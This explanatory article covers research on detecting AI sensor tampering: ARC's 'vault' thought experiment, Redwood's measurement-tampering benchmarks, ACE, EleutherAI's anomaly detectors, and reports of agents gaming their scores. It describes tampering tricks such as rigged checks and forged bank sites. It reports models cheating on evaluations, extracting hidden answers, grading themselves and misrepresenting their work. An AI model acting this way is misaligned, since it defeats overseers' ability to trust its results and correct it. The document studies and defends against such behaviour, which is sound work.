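Many unusual changes to the vault are harmless. If someone cleans the lens, the picture gets sharper, but light from the diamond still produces it, so the normal explanation should hold. The explanation should also hold under a new lamp if it requires only that some light falls on the diamond. If the explanation relies on the colour of the old lamp's light, the test might raise a false alarm, which the owner could prevent by varying the lighting in the trusted cases.

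Moving the diamond to a stronger room is a harder case. If the camera stays where it is, it shows an empty pedestal, and the plan gets a bad rating regardless of why the pedestal is empty. If the AI moves the camera too, the picture comes from the real diamond, but an explanation that relies on the diamond staying in place no longer applies.

The change that troubles ARC most is a new way of stopping a robber. Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, so it appeared on camera because nobody disturbed it. Now a robber comes, and the AI stops them with an ingenious trap. The diamond is safe, but for a different reason than before. ARC accepts that the test may therefore flag the trap as readily as a photograph over the lens, even though the owner bought the AI to set ingenious traps.

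The proposed remedy adds a pressure plate under the diamond. The owner traces the camera and plate readings back to the latest cause they share. If nobody came or the AI trapped the robber, that cause is the diamond being safe on its plate. A robber who tampers with the sensors has to fake the picture and the weight separately, so the readings agree without sharing that cause.

To apply this, the owner looks for an explanation that accounts for three facts:

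- in trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree;
- in the new case, the camera shows a diamond;
- in the new case, the plate registers the right weight.

The owner treats the plan as suspect if such an explanation can do all this without also accounting for the agreement in the new case. For an honest defence, the explanation has to include the link from the trap to the diamond's safety, and that link also accounts for the agreement. The same issue arises with gliders. A "glider gun", a larger pattern that emits gliders, makes real gliders in an unusual way. The original test would flag them, but the search for a latest common cause might not.

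The remedy could make replicas harder to catch. A copy with the right look and weight also produces both readings, so it might count as their common cause. ARC's treatment of strawberries suggests asking why the look and the weight go together. A diamond has both because it is a diamond, whereas someone had to arrange each of them in a glass copy. This answer is harder to apply to a perfect copy, and it requires the explanation to include causes from before the object was on the pedestal. ARC wrote that it was not sure whether the remedy would work and could not properly evaluate it while its notion of an explanation was still informal.

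David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the normal reason for seeing the diamond can be distinguished from other reasons at all. In Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot the robots down, and the diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. It is hard to say whether the diamond stayed there for the usual reason. Matolcsi can't see how a test would accept this case and still reject tampering.

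His former colleagues agreed that a plain comparison with trusted cases would sometimes raise false alarms, but they expected this only in outlandish situations, while he expected it whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He also wondered whether they really disagreed, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

### Deleting half of a plan

By the time Matolcsi left, ARC's proposal for separating harmless novelty from tampering relied on what happens when only part of the AI's plan takes effect. If the AI protects the diamond honestly and half of its commands go missing, the robber may succeed, in which case all the cameras will show an empty pedestal. If the AI tampers with two cameras and the commands for one go missing, one camera will show a diamond and the other won't. So the owner uses the predictor to check what the cameras would show after various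 parts of the plan, and treats any contradiction between them as a sign of tampering.

A plan with 100 commands has 2^100 possible parts, but the owner may not have to try many. Suppose there are two cameras, each falsified by a different command, and the owner deletes each command in the plan with a probability of one half. Exactly one of the two falsifying commands will survive half the time, and the chance that this never happens in ten tries is 1 in 1,024. Matolcsi lists the number of possible parts as an objection but doesn't worry much about it.

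Matolcsi takes other difficulties more seriously. The AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras. Carrying out only half of the hiring commands might get nobody hired, and then the cameras would all show that the diamond is gone. It might help to delete parts of the explanation instead of commands, for instance only the fact that the hired people will tamper with the second camera. But the explanation of an honest defence also contains facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea what the cameras would show if that fact were deleted.

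An honest AI can also fail the test. Suppose a robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends all of them. If half of its commands are removed, it defends only some of the cameras, the robber fakes the pictures from the others, and the pictures disagree. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

### What an explanation may take for granted

All these tests need an explanation of why the diamond appears, and explanations have to stop somewhere. Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) gives the example of a language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama". The model learned this from its data, so there is no deeper explanation to find inside it. But if an explanation may stop at any regularity, it could also stop at "the AI behaves well whenever people ask it to", and then the good behavior would need no further explanation.

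Explanations that appeal to goals raise the same difficulty. People explain the food in a shop by saying that the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. Similarly, someone might explain why the cameras show a diamond by saying that a very competent AI wants them to. That explanation is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or covers the lens.

A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that its position had become bolder and clearer. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens within a computation, and to take as given only facts about the outside data, the simpler the better. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact of this kind, but "this model always behaves well" would not qualify because it is about as complicated as the model itself. This position defines more clearly where to stop explaining, but it makes the task much larger.

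ARC had also hoped to catch an AI that protects the diamond only while people are watching. Matolcsi points out that gaining power might be such an AI's reason for everything it does, including guarding the diamond during training and stealing it later. He adds that any training set varied enough to be useful will probably contain some misbehaviour.

### Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

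Even a perfect explanation might not lead to a usable test. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with prime numbers. To check whether a number *n* is prime, the Fermat test picks a smaller number *a* at random, raises it to the power *n*, divides the result by *n* and checks whether the remainder is *a*. A prime always passes. Most other numbers soon fail, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a*.

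The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat primality test because 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one below its prime factors, all divide 560. A prime such as 563 has only itself as a prime factor, so the condition is that 562 divides 562. Both numbers pass, but 563 passes because it is prime and 561 because of several coincidences.

Suppose someone who knows only the Fermat test searches for a prime with some further property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. The vault's owner is in this position if the predictor predicts in the same way that the camera will show a diamond, whether the diamond is there or the camera has been compromised, and no quick calculation can tell the two cases apart. The predictor would then, in some sense, not know which case it was. Neither a reporter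 nor a person studying the predictor's internal workings could reveal the difference.

The comparison with primes is an analogy, and better tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. Mathematicians had no such tests until the 1970s, however, and nobody knows how to derive one automatically from the Fermat test. ARC knew of no case where two mechanisms were clearly different but there was no efficient way to tell them apart. The ARC author still put only about a 20% chance on a general principle strong enough to rule out sensor tampering being true.

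If there isn't one, ARC suggests falling back on other facts about tampering. Owners might make the sensors harder to fool than the diamond is to protect. More modestly, they might make the sensors impossible to fool by accident, then look for signs that the AI is trying to fool them. Or they might show that an AI that understands the room well enough must know whether the diamond is there. ARC was reluctant to rely on the first approach in the original report, and it still finds it frightening to depend on the defenders staying physically stronger.

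### The programme in 2025 and 2026

ARC recommended Matolcsi's critical posts to readers interested in the objections to its plans. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed false alarms among the biggest objections. Matolcsi reported that people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and that his own estimate was much lower.

ARC has since made the vault's problem a lower priority. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 update on ARC's blog that gives one researcher's own view, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". The researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that he can't spell out how it would work, though some of his colleagues remain optimistic. Other researchers have built detectors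 from a model's internal values without the theory. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that such detectors do well on some tasks but not on all.

ARC now works mainly on the explanations themselves. It aims to use a network's internal values to predict how often the network will behave in a given way, even when the behavior is too rare to show up in testing. These predictions should be at least as accurate as estimates made by running the network on many samples with the same amount of computing.

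Christiano came back to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the work is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. He still believes that explanations would let engineers train an AI on the causes of what people observe, which is the idea behind the normal reason. But he says ARC has spent little time on this lately, because finding explanations at all is probably the harder part. A reader asked whether the work would focus on the most advanced models or continue with small networks. The reply was that ARC wants methods that could apply to the most advanced models, but cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

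## Simulated vaults and what experiments on them found

Researchers can test whether a detector distinguishes a safe diamond from a faked one without first having a theory of explanations. They need a small world with a diamond and some sensors, and a model that predicts the sensors' readings. ARC proposed such a world in 2022.

### A vault on a grid

ARC's vault is a grid of squares with walls, a diamond, and rocks of various weights and colours. The diamond starts on a pressure plate, which reports the weight of whatever is on it. Two cameras point at the diamond, and each reports only the colour of whatever is in front of it. A robot moves around the grid and can push the rocks and the diamond. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge.

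The model receives the starting layout and the robot's actions and predicts both colours and the weight at every step. In an honest plan, the robot might trap the robber behind some rocks. In a tampering plan, it might push diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras, let the robber take the diamond, and later push a rock of the same weight as the diamond onto the plate. The detector has to tell these plans apart when the readings look the same.

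ARC thought the model would probably also need to practise predicting the true state of the grid, because three sensors reveal too little about how the world works. The experimenters would then have to act as if they couldn't read that state, since otherwise they could look up where the diamond was.

A second proposal again uses the Game of Life, with two sensors that a passing glider triggers one after the other. An agent that can insert gliders at the edge of the grid could fake the same readings by sending two separate gliders at the right times.

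ARC expected these toy problems to be easy. In such a small world, imitating a human observer is probably no simpler for a model than reporting where the diamond is, so ordinary training on labelled cases should work. That success would reveal little about the full problem. ARC expected a solution based on mechanistic anomaly detection to be harder to find, but fairly likely to work in more difficult cases too. ARC reported no experiment on the grid, and it is unclear whether anyone has built it.

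### A vault made of code

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, did build a vault. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, wrote it as thousands of short programs in the language Python. In each program, the vault is a list that starts with one item, a diamond. A protector's code runs first and a robber's code second, and either can change the list or the functions that inspect it. Three commands then measure the result:

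- the highest shine of any item in the vault, which should be 5;
- the highest hardness of any item, which should also be 5;
- the text that the computer prints when it describes the vault, which should contain the word "Diamond".

The diamond is safe if it is still in the list at the end. A program in which all three measurements are good is a real positive if the diamond is there and a fake positive if it is gone. The table follows one example of each.

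| Stage | Real positive | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Diamond | Diamond |
| Protector | Adds shiny glass after the diamond | Puts a hard rock before the diamond, makes the shine check always return 5, and makes the printed text always mention a diamond |
| Robber | Takes the last item, the glass | Takes the last item, the diamond |
| Left in the vault | Diamond | Rock |
| Shine | 5, from the diamond | 5, from the altered check |
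| Hardness | 5, from the diamond | 5, from the rock |
| Printed text | Contains "Diamond", from the diamond | Contains "Diamond", from the altered text |

The robber's command is the same in both programs. In the first, the protector uses the glass as a decoy. In the second, the rock replicates the diamond's hardness, and the protector tampers directly with the other two measurements.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy action templates and 76 hard ones, which a generator filled in and combined at random into programs. Each program contains one to four protector actions and three to five robber actions. In one published sample, the robber removes up to ten items and stops early only if it comes across a five-dollar bribe.

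The easy templates never produce a good measurement when the diamond is gone. Programs that use only these templates form the trusted data, and their measurements reveal whether the diamond is safe. The untrusted data also use the hard templates. For these, the detectors' training includes the program and its measurements but not the truth. Roger and colleagues made eight versions of the dataset, each leaving out a different quarter of the hard actions. The training data for one version consist of:

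| Training programs | Number | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, all measurements good | 2,500 | Safe |
| Trusted, all measurements bad | 2,500 | Gone |
| Untrusted, real positives | 8,000 | Safe |
| Untrusted, fake positives | 2,000 | Gone |
| Untrusted, all measurements bad | 7,000 | Gone |
| Untrusted, some good and some bad | 3,000 | Almost always gone |

The predictor was a small language model for code with 350 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It read each program but not the program's output, and learned to predict the three measurements and whether all three would be good. Roger and colleagues then tried to turn it into a detector that would give real positives higher scores than fake ones.

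### Scoring a detector

They scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one.

Suppose a detector gives three real positives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fake positives scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a real positive with a fake one, and the real one scores higher in all but the pair of 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets about 0.5. A result well below 0.5 means that the detector has found a real difference but tends to give the fakes higher scores.

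The AUROC measures only the ranking. To use a detector, the owner also has to decide which scores are too low to accept.

### How the detectors work

The simplest baseline trains a model only on trusted programs to predict whether all the measurements will be good. In those programs, the measurements are all good exactly when the diamond is safe, so the model may learn to predict either one, and the training data don't favor the diamond's safety. The direct translator and the human simulator are tied in the same way.

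Another baseline uses the ordinary predictor, trained on all the programs, and the score is its confidence that every measurement will be good. This works only if the predictor happens to be less confident about fake positives, perhaps because a complicated trick is more likely to fail.

The other methods mostly use probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal values. Roger and colleagues kept the trained predictor fixed and trained only the probe. They could train a probe on the trusted programs alone, but it too might just learn to predict whether the measurements will be good.

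The **evidence of tampering** method uses programs where the measurements disagree. If the shine is right but the printed text doesn't mention a diamond, something has probably interfered with one of them. A probe learns to separate the 3,000 untrusted programs with mixed measurements from the 5,000 trusted ones, ignoring the rest of the data. Roger and colleagues hoped that a half-successful trick would leave traces inside the predictor similar to those of a fully successful one.

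"Dirtiness" probing uses only programs where every measurement is positive. The probe learns to separate the 2,500 trusted programs from the 10,000 untrusted ones. Most of the untrusted programs involve no tampering, so these labels don't identify it. The method relies on fake positives being stranger than real ones, so that the probe is more confident that they are untrusted.

The third probing method first deletes some information from the predictor. Real and fake positives both have good measurements, so a probe that detects good measurements can't separate them. Let *z* be the list of the predictor's internal values for one program. Roger and colleagues average *z* over the untrusted programs with all good measurements, then subtract the average over the other untrusted programs. If *d* is the difference and *n* is *d* divided by its length, they replace *z* with

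*z* − (*z* · *n*)*n*.

The dot product *z* · *n* measures how far *z* points in the direction that distinguishes good measurements from bad ones, and the formula removes that part. For example, if *z* is (3, 4) and *n* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A new probe is then trained on the trusted programs to predict whether the diamond is safe. Since the most obvious clue about the measurements is gone, the probe may have to rely on what the predictor has computed about the diamond. Roger and colleagues call this method "probing after concept erasure".

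Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole predictor instead of adding a probe. The predictor has one output for each measurement and another for whether they are all good. By the paper's formula, the separate outputs still train on every program, but the combined output skips untrusted programs where all the measurements are good, because a fake positive there could teach it to count successful tampering as a good result. Ideally, the combined output would then depend on the diamond itself, which makes all the measurements good in trusted programs.

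To get an upper bound, Roger and colleagues also trained on the true answers for untrusted programs, which an owner wouldn't have. They trained a probe in one version and retrained the whole model in another.

### What the 2023 tests found

On the code vault, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91, and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. These three methods, along with probing after concept erasure, all beat the simple baselines.

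Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about whether any technique comes close to the upper bound. They write in their results section that none does, but they list four that do in their summary table. The best detector scores 0.93, and no detector can score above 1, so it is at most 0.07 below the bound. But if the bound were 0.99, it would still misrank seven times as many pairs as a detector at the bound.

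The researchers built three other datasets to see whether the methods worked outside the vault. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target. An auditor in the story checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines the transactions. GPT-4 predicts what each check will find and, separately, whether the money will really be there. In one fake positive, the AI plans to forge the bank's website and send the auditor a phishing email. To make the task harder, the researchers included other stories in which the AI earns the money through hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering even when the profit is real.

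Another dataset consists of instructions for rewriting a text. Each instruction applies only if the text meets some condition, such as having a technical tone. The detector has to work out whether the last condition holds. If it does, the rewritten text should express joy, make predictions and refer to a film. The three measurements check for these features, but other instructions can also produce them. Roger and colleagues admit that the task is convoluted.

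In the last dataset, the task is to judge whether a function in a program is correct, and the measurements are the results of test cases. For example, a function that should add *x* and *y* might return 2*x* instead and still pass if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted examples are functions of no more than four lines.

| | Code vault | Profit stories | Rewritten texts | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
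| AUROC for predicting single measurements | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Evidence of tampering | 0.93 | Best method | Beats baselines | Below baselines |
| Dirtiness | 0.91 | Beats baselines | Beats baselines | Below baselines |
| Concept erasure | Beats baselines | Beats baselines | No reported gain | Below baselines |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 | Poor | No reported gain | Below baselines |
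| Training on the true answers | Highest | Almost perfect | Higher than any method | Low, but well above baselines |

Some detectors that learned only from trusted examples scored well below 0.5 on the stories, meaning that fake successes looked more like the trusted successes than other real successes did. One possible reason is that the trusted stories were short and simple, while many of the other real successes involved elaborate crimes.

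The vault dataset was the easiest to work with and, according to Roger and colleagues, the least realistic. The functions dataset was closest to a problem that programmers actually face, and the new methods did worse than the baselines on it. But the predictor was also least accurate at forecasting test results for functions. If it didn't internally represent what a function did, a probe had little to find. These results therefore can't show whether the methods would fail with a predictor that did represent what the code does.

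### Whether the detectors found tampering or something else

In one of several checks on what the code vault's detectors had learned, Roger and colleagues tested them on hard actions left out of training, and the detectors performed similarly. This is encouraging, because an owner needs a detector that catches tricks nobody has shown it. But the same people designed both the familiar tricks and the new ones, so these may resemble each other more than an AI's tricks would resemble a human's.

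They also replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and other common words, with randomly chosen letters. The predictor's AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements would be good fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the detectors did about as well as before. Roger and colleagues took this as a hint that the models relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than prior knowledge of code. The predictor may therefore have learned patterns specific to this vault without understanding Python.

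Exclusion fine-tuning worked well, but probably not for the reason that inspired it. The method keeps training the separate outputs on the untrusted positives, which was meant to preserve what the predictor knew about the diamond. When Roger and colleagues dropped those examples altogether, the AUROC was 0.90, about the same as for the full method.

They then tried to choose a cutoff without using the true answers. They fitted two bell curves to the detector's scores, one for each kind of positive, and aimed for a cutoff that would let through 5% of the fakes. It let through 3.8% with evidence probing and 3.5% with dirtiness probing.

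That might be good enough for sorting a fixed collection of programs, but it is less reassuring if the AI searches for high-scoring plans. Out of 1,000 tampering plans, about 38 would pass the evidence probe, and the search could pick any of them that scored better than the honest plans. The benchmark didn't test this, because nothing in it was optimized to get past the detector. Roger and colleagues suggested using rewards to train an AI to avoid detection, then measuring how well their methods still worked.

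### What the code vault keeps and what it drops

The code vault keeps the main difficulty of the thought experiment. Its measurements normally depend on the diamond, but some actions break that connection, and the detector's training never includes a program labelled as a successful trick. The code vault also has several measurements, and a trick has to falsify all of them together to succeed. In the vault and the profit stories, an attempt that fails partway can leave contradictory evidence, as if somebody had hacked only one of two cameras.

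As with the vault's extra cameras, a search for high-scoring plans would rarely pick one that fools only some sensors, so evidence probing would have few examples to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a copy of the AI to tamper, preferably somewhere safe. They also see a problem with outside attacks. If a robber attacks the cameras, the predictor may contain much the same signs of attempted tampering whether the attack succeeds or the AI stops it. ARC's test of deleting half a plan has a similar weakness.

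People wrote every template and a random generator combined them, so no AI searched for the best way to fool the measurements. The predictor also reads the robber's code, whereas the original predictor has to forecast what a robber will do. Finally, a patient programmer could work out where the diamond went, though a program can be tedious to follow, so none of the tampering is undetectable in the sense that matters most to ARC.

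The experimenters could also check every answer by running the program. They kept the true answers for untrusted programs out of the detectors' training but used those answers to decide which techniques to present in the main part of the paper. An owner without the true answers couldn't have made that selection and would have had to choose between methods that looked equally plausible, including some that didn't work.

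The test set also leaves out programs in which the diamond is safe and all the measurements are good, but at least one measurement would have been good even without the diamond. These programs made up half of the generated data, and Roger and colleagues used them only for training. They reasoned that either a diamond detector or a tampering detector would remove the AI's incentive to tamper, so neither detector's answer on these programs would be a clear mistake. The reported scores therefore come from cases that divide more cleanly into honest and dishonest outcomes than those the vault's owner would face.

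Roger and colleagues noted in 2023 that a capable chatbot could probably solve some of these tasks if asked, and they had used GPT-4 this way to get the true answers for the stories. They avoided this approach in the tests because it works when a person could also have judged the case. For a trick beyond human understanding, the chatbot might act as a human simulator. They used small predictors trained on measurements to imitate that harder situation, although the vault's tricks were easy for people to understand.

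The Redwood team still thought tampering might be easier to detect than other things an AI knows but people don't, because failed attempts can leave evidence and untampered measurements agree for a common reason. In a later post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, they compared tampering detection with the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. They thought tampering detection was more likely to work, but that solving the broader problem would be more valuable.

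### Training classifiers to disagree

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that uses no measurements from untrusted programs. Because two ideas can fit the trusted data perfectly, the method tries to learn both instead of relying on training to pick the right one.

In the vault, one idea is "the diamond is safe" and the other is "all the measurements are good". ACE trains two classifiers that must both match the trusted labels. It then looks through untrusted programs, without labels or measurements, for those on which the two already disagree most strongly. It trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those programs only. If the method works, each classifier learns a different idea.

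The engineers choose a minimum share of cases on which the classifiers should disagree. With 1,000 programs and a minimum of 10%, ACE would push the classifiers apart on 100 of them. In Redwood's untrusted training data, the two ideas differ almost only on fake positives, which make up 10% of the programs, so a minimum of 50% would force the classifiers to disagree about many programs where both ideas give the same answer. In practice, the minimum starts at zero and rises gradually during training.

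Daniels and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on six other image and language datasets, where they could control how often the two ideas differed. With the minimum set at 10%, ACE did better than the competing methods when the ideas differed in 10% of cases, but its performance fell as they differed more often. With the minimum at 50%, it did best when they differed at least half the time and poorly when they differed less. The vault's owner doesn't know how common tampering is, so the low setting is safer but may miss some of the benefit. Daniels and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the share without true answers for the new cases, using changes in the validation loss, which measures how badly the classifiers meet ACE's goals on data held out from training.

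They report that ACE is competitive with earlier methods on Redwood's benchmark. This is notable because ACE, unlike evidence probing, doesn't need measurements that disagree. An owner could use ACE on plans the AI has never carried out.

ACE still doesn't reveal which classifier is tracking the diamond. Daniels and colleagues suggest using a few true labels from the new cases to choose between them, but nobody can supply those labels when the tampering is undetectable. They also suggest using all the classifiers together to measure uncertainty. The owner could reject any plan on which the classifiers disagree, much as Christiano and colleagues would act on a warning from a single reporter. This works only if at least one classifier has learned to track the diamond, and the owner would also reject good plans whenever the classifiers disagreed about something harmless.

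### Models that give false answers for Bob

Other experiments replace the vault with a language model that has two ways of answering questions. ARC's 2022 post suggested a similar case, in which a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. ARC wanted detectors that could tell such mechanisms apart when the output was the same.

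*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a 2025 paper from the research group EleutherAI, describes tests of this kind. The researchers trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and several other subjects.

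In an earlier version of these datasets, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every abnormal one said "Bob". A detector could do well by noticing that Alice's name was missing. The EleutherAI researchers therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other names of each kind, so a new name or question no longer meant that the prompt was abnormal. This made detection harder on most subjects, sometimes much harder.

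One of their detectors measures how far the model's internal values are from the trusted average, relative to how much each value normally varies. If one value usually stays within 1 of its average and another within 20, a deviation of 5 is suspicious in the first but not in the second. Other detectors estimate how much each part of the model affects the answer, or count internal features that never appeared in the trusted data.

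| Subject | Average AUROC, Mistral | Average AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors often did very well on arithmetic, and some reached 1.000 on addition. On sentiment, their average was close to guessing for both models. Some of their other poor results on Llama can be explained by the model not having properly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly there.

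Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. These cases resemble the vault more closely, because the output looks normal but the model produced it abnormally. For Mistral, the detector based on distance from the trusted average scored 0.828 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 when they wouldn't, so it was detecting more than wrong answers. But the model has to recognise Bob-like names to know which rule to follow, and the detector may have picked up that recognition rather than the faulty reasoning. A plan that tampers with a camera may not contain a similar marker.

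Detectors did better with access to unlabelled test cases. The best detectors with access averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, compared with 0.852 and 0.762 for the best without it. In the vault, such access would mean collecting plans that might involve tampering and looking for groups among them, without needing labels. An owner who has to catch the first serious theft can't count on having such a collection.

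Several detectors that used the models' internal values in different ways succeeded and failed on the same subjects, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between their scores, so they were unlikely to make up for one another's weaknesses. Detectors based on how parts of the model affected its answer were less similar, with a correlation of about 0.60 in one comparison. They sometimes did slightly better than chance where the others had failed, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

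The EleutherAI researchers also tried a probe that learned to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. Earlier work at Anthropic had used a similar probe to catch models with deliberately planted bad behaviour, but this version averaged only 0.642 on Mistral. They concluded that anomaly detectors might be useful when mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better tests. Detection was generally harder in Llama, the more capable of the two models, though the researchers couldn't tell from a single pair whether this would hold for capable models in general.

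## How closely the vault resembles the AI systems now in use

The detectors described so far worked on invented vaults, or on models that researchers had trained to answer wrongly. Companies have also released AI systems that carry out long tasks, and many of these are language-model agents. In such an agent, a model trained on text writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. A typical job is to fix a program until its tests pass, and most parts of the vault have a counterpart in that job.

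| In the vault | In a programming job |
|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The program does what the user wanted |
| Camera footage | Test results and the agent's closing message |
| Plan | The commands the agent runs |
| Sensor tampering | Making the tests pass without repairing the program |
| Rating | A score from a grading program or a reviewer |

### Learning from scores instead of searching through plans

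The vault's AI searches through plans, whereas most language-model agents use a policy, a learned way of choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. During training, the model attempts many tasks, and developers adjust it to make the actions that earned high scores more likely.

Training on scores makes some tampering less likely than it is in the vault. The vault's search can select a trick that nobody has ever tried, while training can only reinforce something the agent has done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent tries a certain trick once in 10,000 attempts. There is about a 61% chance that it never tries the trick in 5,000 attempts, but in a million attempts it will try it about 100 times. If the task is too hard to solve honestly, the attempts that use the trick may be the only ones that score anything, so training will make the trick more common, just as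 a skilled robber makes the vault's search more likely to select tampering.

Agents can also raise their scores by interfering with the grading, which would not help the vault's AI because the search scores its plan before the AI acts. An agent is usually scored after it acts, often by a grader that has to run the agent's own code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, therefore treats that code as potentially hostile. Its grader rebuilds the program from the source files, and a step scores zero if any of the tests fail to run.

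An agent trained on scores doesn't have to predict the results of its actions, so it is less certain to know what it has done than the vault's AI is. It might only have picked up the habit of issuing a command that tends to raise its score. Questioning the agent would then reveal nothing, though a blind habit would probably be easy to spot in its actions. Christiano and colleagues think their problem carries over "almost verbatim" to agents trained on scores, provided the agent has acquired knowledge that helps it do well in training.

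### Models that exploit their scores

Current agents do tamper with the measures people use to score them. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it.

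METR (2026) found that the estimate depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
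| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. But an evaluator who missed all the cheating would have concluded that Sol could handle tasks more than 20 times as long as METR's standard method indicates. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks, which fits the idea that hard tasks encourage tampering. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

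METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, but other models cheat too. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models a set of 38 tasks. They told the models to reach a pass mark and neither requested nor forbade cheating. Every model cheated on at least three tasks. The cheating rate was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrow programming tasks.

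These tests measure what finished models do, so they don't isolate the cause, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models exploit the scoring. Still, developers train such models to score well, and the models exploited the scoring without anyone asking them to. That is good evidence for one part of the vault story, that optimising a measure can lead an AI to tamper with it.

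The tests provide much less evidence about tampering that nobody can detect. METR and Huang's team could report only cases that somebody had noticed, so their reports would not include undetectable tampering even if it had happened. METR describes Sol's misbehaviour as fairly overt.

### Tests, logs and audits instead of one picture

People who check an agent's work have more evidence than the vault's judges. They can look at test results, the changed files and a log of every command, even months later. Some of this evidence works like a held-out sensor, because the agent's score doesn't depend on it. The extra evidence makes tampering easier to catch. It also makes tampering less likely if developers penalise what they find, although the agent will still gain from tricks that auditors miss.

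This advantage shrinks when the agent produces the evidence itself. In the open-ended tasks, Huang and colleagues let agents design experiments, evaluate the results and write the reports. In one task, every participating model built its own evaluation and graded itself. The narrow tasks required a working program that somebody else could run. Control over the evidence plausibly explains much of the tenfold gap in cheating, but it may not explain all of it, because the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways.

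In a separate experiment, the researchers allowed agents to cheat and had three language models review each result. The reviewers saw only the submitted code and the reported score. They missed 33 of 505 confirmed cheats, or 6.5%, and flagged none of the 102 honest submissions. The true miss rate may be higher, because other language models had confirmed the cheats, and a cheat that both groups missed would not be among the 505. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping some metrics outside the agent's control and recalculating results independently, on data chosen to expose likely exploits.

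Auditors can sometimes estimate how much they have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 80 cheats in a set of records, another finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 48 of the first one's 80, or 60%. If the two work independently, the second has probably found about 60% of all the cheats, so the total is about 100. Together they have found 92, which leaves about eight undiscovered. But the estimate leaves out cheats that neither reviewer could ever recognise, because those don't affect any of these numbers.

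Many users never look at an agent's logs and rely on its closing message, which is then their equivalent of the vault's camera. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's next flagship model, describes tests for misleading messages, such as false claims to have checked the work. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty. Another model, Sol, misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra when both reasoned at maximum effort.

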